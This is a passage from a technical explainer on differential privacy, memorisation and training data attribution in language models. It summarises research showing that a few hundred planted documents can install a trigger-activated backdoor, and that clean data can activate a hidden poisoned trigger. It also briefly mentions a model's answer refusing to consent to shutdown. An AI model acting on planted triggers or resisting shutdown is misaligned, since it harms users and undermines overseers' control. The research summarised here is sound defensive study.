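- the mechanisms, meaning the noisy computations that the system has actually run
- the realised answers

For a chatbot, these are roughly the rules for handling any conversation, the computations the actual prompts triggered, and the text users received.

Each additional level can allow arbitrarily more answers under the same guarantee. To show the value of knowing the mechanisms, Taylor and colleagues describe a system that normally publishes nothing about the data. In each round, there is a one in a thousand chance that the next round will publish the entire database, and the system announces this beforehand. A filter that checks the next mechanism can simply stop in time. A filter that uses only the plan has to choose its stopping point without that warning. At $\delta = 10^{-9}$, checking the mechanism allows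 at least 631 answers on average, while using the plan alone allows at most 1.001. (These averages leave out the longest runs, up to a total probability of $\delta$, because DP permits anything to happen that rarely.)

A simplified version of their other example shows the value of the answers. Each query returns one of three symbols, with these probabilities:

| Answer | With the record | Without the record | Realised loss |
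|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.001 | 0.00037 | 1 |
| − | 0.00037 | 0.001 | −1 |
| blank | 0.99863 | 0.99863 | 0 |

Suppose the budget is $\varepsilon = 1$ with $\delta = 10^{-9}$. A filter that reads the answers can continue through every blank and stop after the first + or −. The realised loss then never exceeds 1 in either direction, so the guarantee holds even with $\delta = 0$. The filter allows about 730 answers on average.

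A filter that ignores the answers must account for the possibility of two + symbols in a row, which would give a loss of 2. The chance of this is one in a million, far greater than $\delta$, so the filter has to stop after one answer. In the full version of the example, a filter that reads the answers permits at least 415 of them on average, compared with at most 1.54 for one that doesn't.

Taylor and colleagues designed these systems to make the differences large, and they note that the gain may be small elsewhere. The second example resembles a document that rarely matters to any answer, but its blanks have a loss of exactly zero, whereas a document in a model's training data may slightly change the probability of every token.

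### Why stopping at the budget isn't enough

Adding up the realised losses and stopping when they reach $\varepsilon$ worked above because no single answer could take the total past the budget. The rule can fail when an answer can have a larger loss. If the total is 0.9 and the next answer has a loss of 3, the total is already over budget by the time the rule stops.

A more careful rule checks before each answer that the chance of going over $\varepsilon$ is at most $\delta$. Taylor and colleagues show in their earlier paper on filters that use realised losses that this fails too. For example, a system might publish the whole database with probability one in a million and otherwise return a blank. If $\delta$ is also one in a million, the first answer passes the check. If that answer is blank, the realised loss is still zero, so the next answer carries the same risk and also passes. The filter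 keeps allowing answers until the database is published, which has a 63% chance of happening within a million answers.

The mistake is to use the full $\delta$ again in every round, when it is supposed to cover the whole interaction. If the chance of disclosure in each answer were a tenth of $\delta$, a filter could safely allow ten answers, but it would have to count them. It can't get that count from the realised loss, which stays at zero. Taylor and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic filter can be both safe for every system and minimally useful if it uses only the realised loss so far and the mechanisms still to come. A filter can avoid this problem by counting rounds or making some decisions at random.

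If the filter must satisfy $\delta = 0$, a safe rule is to reject the next query if any possible answer would take the realised loss over $\varepsilon$. With Gaussian noise, some possible answer always would, so this rule rejects every query.

Taylor and colleagues constructed a filter that allows a positive $\delta$. It looks one step ahead and determines, before releasing each answer, whether another will follow, so the decision to stop doesn't depend on the last answer released. The operator sets a maximum number of answers and divides $\delta$ among them. In a test on noisy counts with a total $\delta$ of 0.001 and a maximum of 48 answers, the filter reserved 0.00056 for the risk that the final answer would go over budget and about 0.000009 per round for the risk that its look-ahead would be wrong. It was slightly more likely than a Rényi filter to stop within the first few answers, but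 much more likely to keep going for a long time.

For a noisy count, the look-ahead takes one simple comparison. In general, the filter has to consider every pair of neighbouring datasets and every request the analyst might make next. For a language model, that would mean every possible training set and every possible prompt. An operator could restrict the prompts, but not the possible training sets.

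### Totals reported afterwards

An odometer guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the realised loss never exceeds the reported total. Here too, using the answers can help a great deal. In one system constructed by Taylor and colleagues, an odometer that uses the answers has a maximum overshoot of at most 2 on average. Without the answers, the overshoot must grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

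Nobody could have promised the reported total beforehand as a DP guarantee. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, illustrate this with a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset half the time and nothing otherwise. If nothing comes out, a report of $\varepsilon = 0$ is correct, because the blank output revealed nothing. But everyone in the dataset faced a 50% chance of full exposure, and no finite $\varepsilon$ with a small $\delta$ describes that risk. The lower figure that Lécuyer's odometer gave when he stopped training early was also an after-the-fact bound. His paper appears to claim that this bound is ordinary DP, but Räisä and colleagues argue that it can't be.

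Researchers call such after-the-fact bounds *ex-post* guarantees. They are useful when an analyst needs a certain accuracy and wants to spend as little privacy as possible to reach it. The simplest kind requires the realised loss to be at most the reported $\varepsilon$ for every output. A common relaxation allows exceptions with total probability $\delta$, but Räisä and colleagues prove that it doesn't survive post-processing. A small example shows how it can break. Suppose the reported bound is always a factor of 2 (so $\varepsilon = \log 2$) and $\delta = 0.01$:

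| Output | With the record | Without the record | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0 | infinite |
| b | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 |
| c | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| a or b, merged | 0.21 | 0.10 | 2.1 |

Only output a breaks the bound, and it has probability 0.01. If someone replaces a and b with a single label, that label breaks the bound and has probability 0.21. Relabelling reveals nothing new, but it makes the guarantee false, whereas ordinary DP still holds because 0.21 is exactly 2 × 0.10 + 0.01. Failing under relabelling would be a serious weakness for a chatbot's ledger, since people often summarise and edit what a chatbot tells them.

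Räisä and colleagues study a Rényi version that does survive post-processing. If $L$ is the realised loss and $\hat\rho$ is the total reported with the output, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(\alpha-1)(L - \hat\rho)}\right] \le 1.$$

This is the inequality $\mathbb{E}[M_k] \le 1$ from the proof of Feldman and Zrnic's theorem, with the reported total in place of the charges. The inequality still holds without a fixed budget, but the guarantee then comes after the fact rather than in advance. An analyst can therefore add up the Rényi charges, stop whenever she likes and report the sum, without the rounding in Feldman and Zrnic's tracker. By Markov's inequality, the realised loss exceeds the reported sum by more than $\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$ with probability at most $\delta$. At $\alpha = 20$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this margin is 0.73.

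If the reported total can never exceed some cap, the procedure also satisfies ordinary RDP with that cap, so the two kinds of guarantee can work together. In one experiment, Räisä and colleagues generated synthetic census records, starting with a Rényi loss of 0.01 and raising it in steps towards 1 until a classifier trained on the records was accurate enough. Each new release added only the difference from the previous level, because they combined it with the earlier releases. Apart from small additional losses from choosing statistics and checking accuracy, the loss guaranteed in advance was at most 1, and the loss reported afterwards was the level at which they stopped.

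These reported totals depend on the path the analysis took, but each charge still covers every answer a query might have produced. The totals are also the same for every record. The inequality would also hold for one record's individual charges, but the operator would again have to keep the total of those charges secret.

The version of per-instance loss used by Redberg and Wang comes closest to recording what the model actually said, because it depends on the released output as well as the person and the real dataset. They calculated it for a small classifier that separates two groups of points. When the released model was close to the best one, points near the boundary between the groups had the highest losses. When they rotated the model far from the best one, the points it classified worst had the highest losses. The same point can therefore have a high or low loss depending on which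 model is released. For a chatbot, this loss would have the same drawbacks as other per-instance losses, which take too much computation to calculate for every document and are unsafe to publish or to use for dropping documents.

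## What counts as one example when people and facts appear in many documents?

DP compares two datasets that differ in one protected unit and are otherwise identical. This works well for a hospital table with one row per patient, but text is harder to divide into such units. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe a woman called Alice who texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children and later tells Charlie about the divorce in another conversation. If a model trains on these messages, removing any one of them still leaves information about the divorce in the training data.

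### What each unit promises

The protected unit determines how much text the comparison removes:

| Protected unit | What the comparison removes | What still refers to the divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | One sentence of one message | All the other messages |
| Sequence | One block of text, such as 1,024 tokens | Any message in another block |
| Document (here, a conversation) | Everything Alice and Bob wrote to each other | Bob's message to Charlie |
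| User | Everything Alice wrote | Bob's question and his message to Charlie |

A guarantee for single sentences can protect a password that appears only once, but Brown and colleagues consider it inadequate for most private information. They think it makes more sense to protect all of a user's data, which they say is what the original definition of DP intended.

To train VaultGemma, Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together into one. A single sequence can therefore contain several people's writing, while one person's writing can be spread over thousands of sequences. In the announcement of *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They say it would be better to protect users than sequences wherever data is clearly linked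 to people.

Even that doesn't help someone who wrote none of the text. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron gave a colleague his wife's social security number. She didn't work there, so removing everything she wrote would leave the number in the data. Groups can also share a secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing anything. Removing one journalist's emails would have left the secret in everyone else's.

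Brown and colleagues say the ideal would be "secret-level" DP, under which adding or removing any piece of private information would barely affect the model. But to apply it, someone would have to find every passage that reveals each secret, including passages that reveal it only indirectly, such as Bob's question about custody. DP is useful partly because it avoids such judgements about content.

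### Facts that other people supply

Researchers have long disagreed about whether correlated records break DP's guarantee or merely fall outside it. Tschantz and colleagues based their example of Ada and Byron, the mother and son in a genetic survey, on work by Kifer and Machanavajjhala. They list that work among several papers that describe DP as requiring independent records.

*Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) uses the example of a flu count among people who meet each other. Suppose ten people share a house, and someone publishes the number who have flu, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. An attacker wants to know whether one resident is ill and starts with even odds. If the attacker already knows everyone else's status, the resident's status changes the count by 1, and the attacker's best guess is right 52% of the time. But if the flu always infects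 either everyone or nobody, the count changes by 10 and the best guess is right 69% of the time.

According to *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016), the parameter that limits what someone can infer about a person may, in the extreme case, be $n$ times as large as $\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of people in the dataset.

In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal describes an attack on real data in which he and his colleagues used people's social connections to infer their locations from differentially private answers. He concludes that DP "implicitly assumes" independent records and needs more noise when records are correlated.

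Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, objected in the comments that DP requires no such assumption. He argued that it hides the data that come *from* each person, but not all data *about* each person. It guarantees that nothing bad will happen as a result of someone's participation, however closely the records are related. If a relative's genome reveals something about you, withholding your own genome wouldn't have kept it secret.

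Mittal replied that this is exactly the problem, because secrets of this kind are common in social, genetic and communication data. People may expect a protection that DP doesn't offer. They may also be unable to withhold their own record. In the flu example, a school or workplace decides whether everyone takes part.

McSherry is right about the mathematics, because the causal limit that Tschantz and colleagues describe doesn't assume independence. In the same discussion, Changchang Liu, who worked on the attack with Mittal, said that an attacker who knew the correlations still gained some information at $\varepsilon = 0$. This also supports McSherry, because the answers don't depend on the data at that setting, so the information must have come from the correlations the attacker already knew.

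A small bound on the influence of Alice's messages still holds even if the model reveals her divorce after learning about it from Bob. Limiting the influence of everything written *about* Alice requires treating all those texts as a group.

### Bounds for groups

A guarantee for one record implies a weaker one for several. Let $p_0$ be the probability of some event when all $m$ records in a group are present, and $p_j$ its probability after removing $j$ of them. DP gives $p_0 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_1 + \delta$ and $p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_2 + \delta$, so $p_0 \le e^{2\varepsilon} p_2 + \delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$. Continuing until the whole group is gone gives

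$$p_0 \le e^{m\varepsilon}\, p_m + \delta\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(m-1)\varepsilon}\right).$$

This is called *group privacy*. The new $\varepsilon$ is $m$ times the old one, and the new $\delta$ grows exponentially.

Zhang applies the formula to a patient with twenty records in a retrieval system. If the system protects each document with $\varepsilon = 10$, the patient's $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 200. The allowance $\delta$ becomes useless even sooner. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$ for one document, two documents have a $\delta$ of $10^{-4}(1 + e^{10})$, or about 2.2, and a $\delta$ of 1 or more guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. VaultGemma's $\delta$ is much smaller, but the same formula gives a value above 1 at 13 sequences.

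The group privacy formula must hold for every possible algorithm, so a calculation for a particular algorithm can give a better bound. Suppose twenty records each contribute 1 to a sum with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10. Each record alone has $\varepsilon = 0.53$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. For all twenty together, the group privacy formula gives $\varepsilon = 10.6$ but raises $\delta$ to about 0.06. Treating the group as one record that contributes 20 gives $\varepsilon = 12.5$ and keeps $\delta$ at $10^{-6}$.

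Under per-document accounting, an operator therefore can't find a person's total loss by adding up the totals of their documents. If two documents each contribute 1 to the same noisy sum, together they contribute 2, and their joint loss is four times the loss of either one because Rényi loss grows with the square of the contribution. If they contribute to different sums, the joint loss is twice the loss of either one. If one contributes 1 and the other −1 to the same sum, they cancel and the joint loss is zero.

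If an individual filter gives every document a budget $B$, twenty documents by one person could have a joint privacy loss of up to $400B$ for noisy sums. To enforce a tighter limit, the operator has to combine each person's contributions before calculating the loss.

### Making each person one record

Most work on differential privacy protects individual examples, as Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to protect everything a user contributes.

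*Example-level sampling* keeps at most $G$ examples from each user and runs ordinary DP-SGD on them. Charles and colleagues calculate the guarantee for a whole user from the exact distribution of how many of that user's examples land in the same batch, rather than from the general formula for groups. That number is usually far smaller than $G$. In their calculations for up to ten examples per user, $\varepsilon$ grew almost in proportion to $G$, while under the general formula it grew exponentially.

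*User-level sampling* forms each batch by sampling users instead of examples. It averages the gradients of up to $G$ examples from each sampled user, clips each user's average, and adds noise to the sum of the clipped averages. Each user then counts as a single record, so the accounting is the same as for one example in DP-SGD.

Averaging helps most when a user's examples differ from each other. The average of 16 gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they all point in the same direction, but length 1/4 if they are all at right angles to each other. With a shorter average, the trainer can set a lower clipping limit and add less noise.

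The drawback is computation. If the trainer can compute 1,024 gradients per step, taking 16 from each user leaves room for only 64 users. Charles and colleagues compared the methods with equal computation and found that user-level sampling was significantly better when the privacy guarantee was strict or a lot of computation was available. Example-level sampling did better in some other settings. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters and scaled the methods to hundreds of thousands of users. For speed, they shuffled the data instead of drawing random batches, and they warn that guarantees computed this way shouldn't be reported for sensitive data.

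Both methods also require every example to belong to exactly one user, but an email thread or a group chat belongs to several. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which an example can have many owners. The trainer must first choose a subset of the data in which no user is linked to more than a set number of examples. A lower limit reduces the noise needed but discards more text, and what remains may be less representative. The paper reports that a simple greedy algorithm, which makes its choices one at a time, was competitive with more elaborate versions in most tests.

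The individual filter's guarantee also seems to fail when texts belong to more than one person, as it did with per-instance losses in the income example. If removing Alice also removes the emails she shares with Bob, the privacy loss recorded for Bob depends on whether she is in the dataset. A filter for people would need either a rule that assigns every text to one person or a proof that covers shared texts.

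Brown and colleagues note that one typically can't link each piece of information in a web-scraped dataset to a specific owner. User-level training is therefore more practical for emails, chats or phone keyboards, where people have accounts, although someone who opens 100 accounts still counts as 100 people.

### Copies and near-copies

Google's test of VaultGemma found no memorised text in about a million training samples. Diwan, Wang and Alabi point out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most of those samples probably appeared only once. They instead tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text.

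Diwan and colleagues ran Google's test on 14,460 such passages, with three models trained without DP for comparison:

| Model | Exact continuations |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% |

Private training seems to have reduced copying of repeated text by about 30% compared with similar models, but did not prevent it. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's copying rate rose to 9.8%.

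This doesn't contradict Google's guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. In one case, VaultGemma correctly completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character string that identifies a file. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about one in $10^{24}$. If only five training sequences had contained the hash, group privacy would limit the chance of reproducing it to about four in ten million. With ten sequences, the limit would still be below 1%, so the hash probably appeared in more than ten. Nobody outside Google can check this, because the training data are not public.

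Removing exact duplicates before training would help, but near-copies also count. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that planted ten versions of a passage in a model's training data and measured how well an attacker could tell that the model had seen it. The attack scores were as follows, where 0.5 is chance:

| Planted text | Attack score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
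| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions with about a third of the tokens replaced | 0.68 |

Overlapping fragments of different versions of a document combine in the model's memory. An operator who limited each document's influence separately would have to search for inexact copies as well as exact ones to find how many documents belong to a group. Paraphrases are even harder to find. Brown and colleagues note that removing duplicates might not have hidden the Panama Papers, because the journalists' emails discussed the same secret in different words.

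Duplicates can also make an example's influence look smaller than it is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if its training set contains at least one of two identical documents. Removing only one changes nothing, so each has a per-instance loss of zero, but removing both changes the answer. If the model instead answers correctly only when both documents are in the training set, removing either one changes the answer, and adding the two effects counts the same change twice.

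DP guarantees and individual losses handle the duplicates correctly, because they also cover datasets with only one copy left.

### A few hundred documents can be enough

Data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful training examples, shows how much a small group of training examples can affect a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

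The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues also found in fine-tuning experiments that success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. In another of their tests, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

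Group privacy gives almost no protection against 250 planted documents. If each document has $\varepsilon = 2$, all 250 together have $\varepsilon = 500$, which allows a behaviour to become about $10^{217}$ times as likely. To keep the group's $\varepsilon$ at 1, each document would need $\varepsilon = 0.004$. The figures are worse for a per-sequence guarantee like VaultGemma's, because the planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens and would usually span at least two sequences.

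These calculations don't show that the backdoor would survive private training. Group privacy gives only an upper limit, and clipping and noise might stop the model from learning the behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained their models without these protections, so their results can't show whether that would happen.

The gap between 100 and 250 documents also shows why estimating each document's influence separately can mislead. Removing 150 of the 250 would probably remove the backdoor, but removing just one would probably change very little. Adding up 250 such small effects could therefore suggest that the whole group hardly matters.

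### When harmless data bring out a hidden effect

The effect of a group can also depend on the data around it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written the lists in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German.

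Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the German instruction and for requests that didn't mention Michael. The model then answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on only the original 5,000 lists still produced no German, so longer training wasn't the cause. Using 20 times as many German-instructed lists, without ordinary ones, raised the rate to at most 4%.

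They found the same pattern elsewhere:

| Experiment | Behaviour with the trigger, before clean data | After adding clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Old-fashioned bird names lead a model to answer like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks lead a model to give harmful answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Wrong labels on marked images lead a digit classifier to misread other marked digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

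In the cheating experiment, the size of the training set stayed fixed, so clean examples replaced some of the poisoned ones. But the effect isn't universal. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, another model, Gemma 3 4B, still learned to answer in German, and did so 74% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (writing lists) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Suppose the task has a signal of strength 3 and the trigger a signal of strength 1, and the model looks for the smallest weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that fit the data:

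$$3w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The solution is $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The task accounts for 0.9 of the behaviour and the trigger for only 0.1, so mentioning Michael in an ordinary conversation has little effect. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so including them adds the condition $3w_1 = 0$. Then $w_2$ has to be 1, and the trigger alone produces the full behaviour.

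In the German experiment, neither the poisoned lists nor the clean lists had any effect alone, but together they produced a rate of 72%. Removing either group would lower the rate by 72 percentage points. These two reductions add up to 144 points, twice the actual change, so no fixed division of credit between the groups fits the result.

Clarke and colleagues warn that safety methods may miss such effects if they check training data in isolation. Per-instance losses have the same weakness, because they describe only one training set. A DP guarantee still holds after someone adds more data, but it is too loose to be useful for a group of 5,000 examples, because the group's $\varepsilon$ would be 50 even with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for each example.

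## Does a worst-case bound say how much an example influenced an answer?

A DP guarantee soon becomes meaningless as a group grows, because $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by the group's size. The guarantee can be just as uninformative for a single example if $\varepsilon$ is large. A low limit shows that an example had little effect on any answer, but under a high limit the example may have decided the answer or had no effect. For example, a program that ignores its data and always prints "yes" satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 0$, so it also satisfies DP with $\varepsilon = 10$.

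### What each value of ε permits

An attacker's advantage is the gap between their rates of correct and false claims that a record was in the dataset. Zhang restates the limit that DP puts on it:

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

The same limit applies to the change that a record can make to the probability of any answer. Zhang also derives a limit on the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is chance. With $\delta = 0$, the limits are:

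| $\varepsilon$ | Largest advantage | Largest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit of 0.46 is tighter than the limit of 0.63 that Ravikumar and colleagues proved for memorisation scores. Their proof uses the DP inequality in only one direction, while the proof of the 0.46 limit uses it in both.

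At $\varepsilon = 10$, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Zhang therefore treats the AUCs near 0.5 in attacks on private retrieval systems as evidence about those systems rather than as a consequence of the guarantee. Zhang also found no justification for $\varepsilon = 10$ based on how anyone would deploy these systems; it is roughly the value at which the methods start to be useful.

### What the number leaves out

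Even when $\varepsilon$ is fairly small, you can't tell from it which answer an example changed, or in which direction. If a model trained without a certain document outputs "yes" half the time, at $\varepsilon = 1$ a model trained with it may output "yes" anywhere from 18% to 82% of the time.

A higher bound also doesn't mean that a source had more influence. Suppose a ledger lists totals of 0.1 for a letter and 1 for an encyclopedia article. The letter might have raised the chance of "yes" by four percentage points, which its total allows, while the article changed nothing. Privacy losses can still be a useful hint, as in Sepahvand and colleagues' unlearning experiments, but the definition of DP doesn't guarantee this.

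To find out what an example actually did, researchers estimate its effect instead of bounding it. This is the aim of training data attribution.

### Retraining and memorisation scores

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to train many models with it and many without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, note that measuring one example's effect with an error of $\sigma$ takes about $1/\sigma^2$ training runs. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000, with an error below 0.1, would take millions of runs.

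Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation needed by using every model to measure every example. They trained each model on a random 70% of the data. To estimate an example's memorisation score, they compared the models that trained on it with those that didn't. They used the same models to estimate how much each training example helps with each test example. By their error formula, 4,000 models give a typical error of at most 0.035. They trained 4,000 models on each of MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos.

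About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

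By the formula for the advantage, DP guarantees that every memorisation score is below 0.3 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.62.

Averaging over random subsets slightly changes what the score measures. If either of two identical examples is enough for a correct answer, each scores about 0.3 instead of zero, because a random subset with 70% of the data omits the other copy about 30% of the time.

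Nobody can train a frontier language model thousands of times. Feldman and Zhang tried to avoid repeated full training by training a network once and then retraining only its last layer on different subsets of the training data. This method failed completely to detect memorised examples.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. It asks how the trained weights would move if the example counted slightly less, and then extends that small change to full removal. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the model's error on example $i$, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and $N$ the number of examples. The predicted change in a measurement $m$ when example $i$ is removed is

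$$\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla m^{\top} H^{-1} g_i.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. If the error is nearly flat in some direction, a small push from one example can move the weights a long way. The usual derivation assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training reaches it, which is unrealistic for neural networks.

A large model has billions of weights, so nobody can compute $H^{-1}$ exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training text behind an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 results had only short phrases in common with the answer. For the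 52-billion-parameter model, the top result was a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many texts.

Grosse and colleagues checked that their approximation matched another theoretical quantity, which describes small changes near the trained weights. They didn't check these results by retraining, and they left open how well that quantity reflects real training. They also analysed only some of the model's layers and searched only part of its training text, so they probably missed more influential passages.

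Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions can look worse than they are, because the effect of removing one example from a large dataset is small compared with the noise between training runs. Their method trains several models from different random starts, calculates how each would shift without the example, and compares the original models with the shifted ones. They tested it by removing a group of examples from a small dataset on concrete strength. The shifted models were closer than the originals to models retrained without the group. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, calculating these shifts through a long enough training run gives nearly the same answer as an influence function. The experiments were small, so they don't show how well this works for language models.

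*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a system learns from its own interactions, changing one example can change what the system does next, and therefore which data it later collects. An estimate that treats the rest of the data as fixed leaves out this effect.

### Following the whole training run

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways to test attribution methods. Researchers either check whether a method finds documents already known to support a fact, or remove random parts of the data, retrain, and compare the results with the method's predictions. They usually score the retraining test with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks all the retrained models correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

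*MAGIC* introduced a method that does very well on this test. It gives each training example a weight of 1 and works backwards through every step of training to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect one answer. Adding up the results for any group of examples predicts the effect of removing that group. The method keeps the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so it estimates how the examples affected one particular model.

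When random sets of 1% of the data were removed, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse when more data was removed. The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. An easy way to achieve this is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the analysis can't measure the influence of data used before that.

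The main obstacle is that the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each answer. For 500 answers, that is as much computation as training the model 1,500 to 2,500 times.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share this work between answers. One backward pass can analyse a weighted mixture of many answers, and their method, SPELL, estimates the influences on each answer from a limited number of mixtures. They tested it with 500 queries on CIFAR-10 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on children's stories. The table shows the correlation with retraining after removing 1% of the data:

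| Backward passes for 500 queries | CIFAR-10 | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (one exact pass per query) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With the number of passes fixed at 50, accuracy fell as the number of queries grew. A provider with a fixed amount of computation would therefore know less about each answer as its model answered more questions.

Other methods use approximations to follow the training run with less computation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the errors in these methods in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. Most of the methods assume the simplest training rule, but developers usually train with AdamW, which adjusts each step using earlier gradients. Correcting for this raised the correlation between the estimates and the effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84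 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B.

The ranges come from different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The estimates got worse with larger steps and with more training after the example. Deng and colleagues warn that people who use these methods usually don't know how large the errors are. They propose a way to predict the size of these errors without retraining, and its predictions correlated with the true errors at 0.83 to 0.89.

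Another approach is to start from an answer and look for the training examples that influenced it. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a model slightly towards an answer it has produced, and slightly away from it, and see which training texts the model then predicts better or worse. This beat earlier methods in their tests, but they still describe finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

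### An estimate with an error limit

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proves a limit on the error of such predictions, under an assumption about training. Most attribution methods assume that the effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of the effects of removing each one. Gunn points out that this can be a poor approximation when someone chooses a difficult group, such as many closely related examples.

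For instance, let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be 0 if two identical documents are in the training set and 1 if they are removed, and suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is

$$f = 1 - w_1 w_2.$$

The chance falls to zero only when both documents are missing. The whole effect is in the product $w_1 w_2$, so the slope of $f$ is zero in both directions at the starting point. A method that adds up separate effects therefore predicts that removing both documents changes nothing.

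Gunn's method keeps terms like this one, and terms that involve three or more examples. There are far too many to store separately, so the method runs the training calculation along random directions in the space of example weights and saves compressed summaries. These can later be combined to predict how the model would have answered if a given small group of examples had been left out of training. The question doesn't have to be known in advance, as it does for the method in *MAGIC*.

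The error limit applies if training is "stable", roughly meaning that the terms shrink quickly as they involve more examples. Gunn found this assumption reasonable in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, but nobody has shown that it holds for a frontier model. The compute and storage required also grow with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 would require 10,000 times as much training compute and storing 10,000 models.

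An error of 0.01 would still be far too large for some purposes. For example, the probability that a model writes one particular long passage is usually much smaller than 0.01. One could predict the logarithm of the probability instead, but training would then have to be stable for that measurement too.

### Why a privacy filter can't use these estimates

Feldman and Zrnic's filter is safe only if every charge is at least as large as the record's true individual loss. An attribution score used as a charge may be too low, and a high average correlation doesn't rule out large errors on particular questions.

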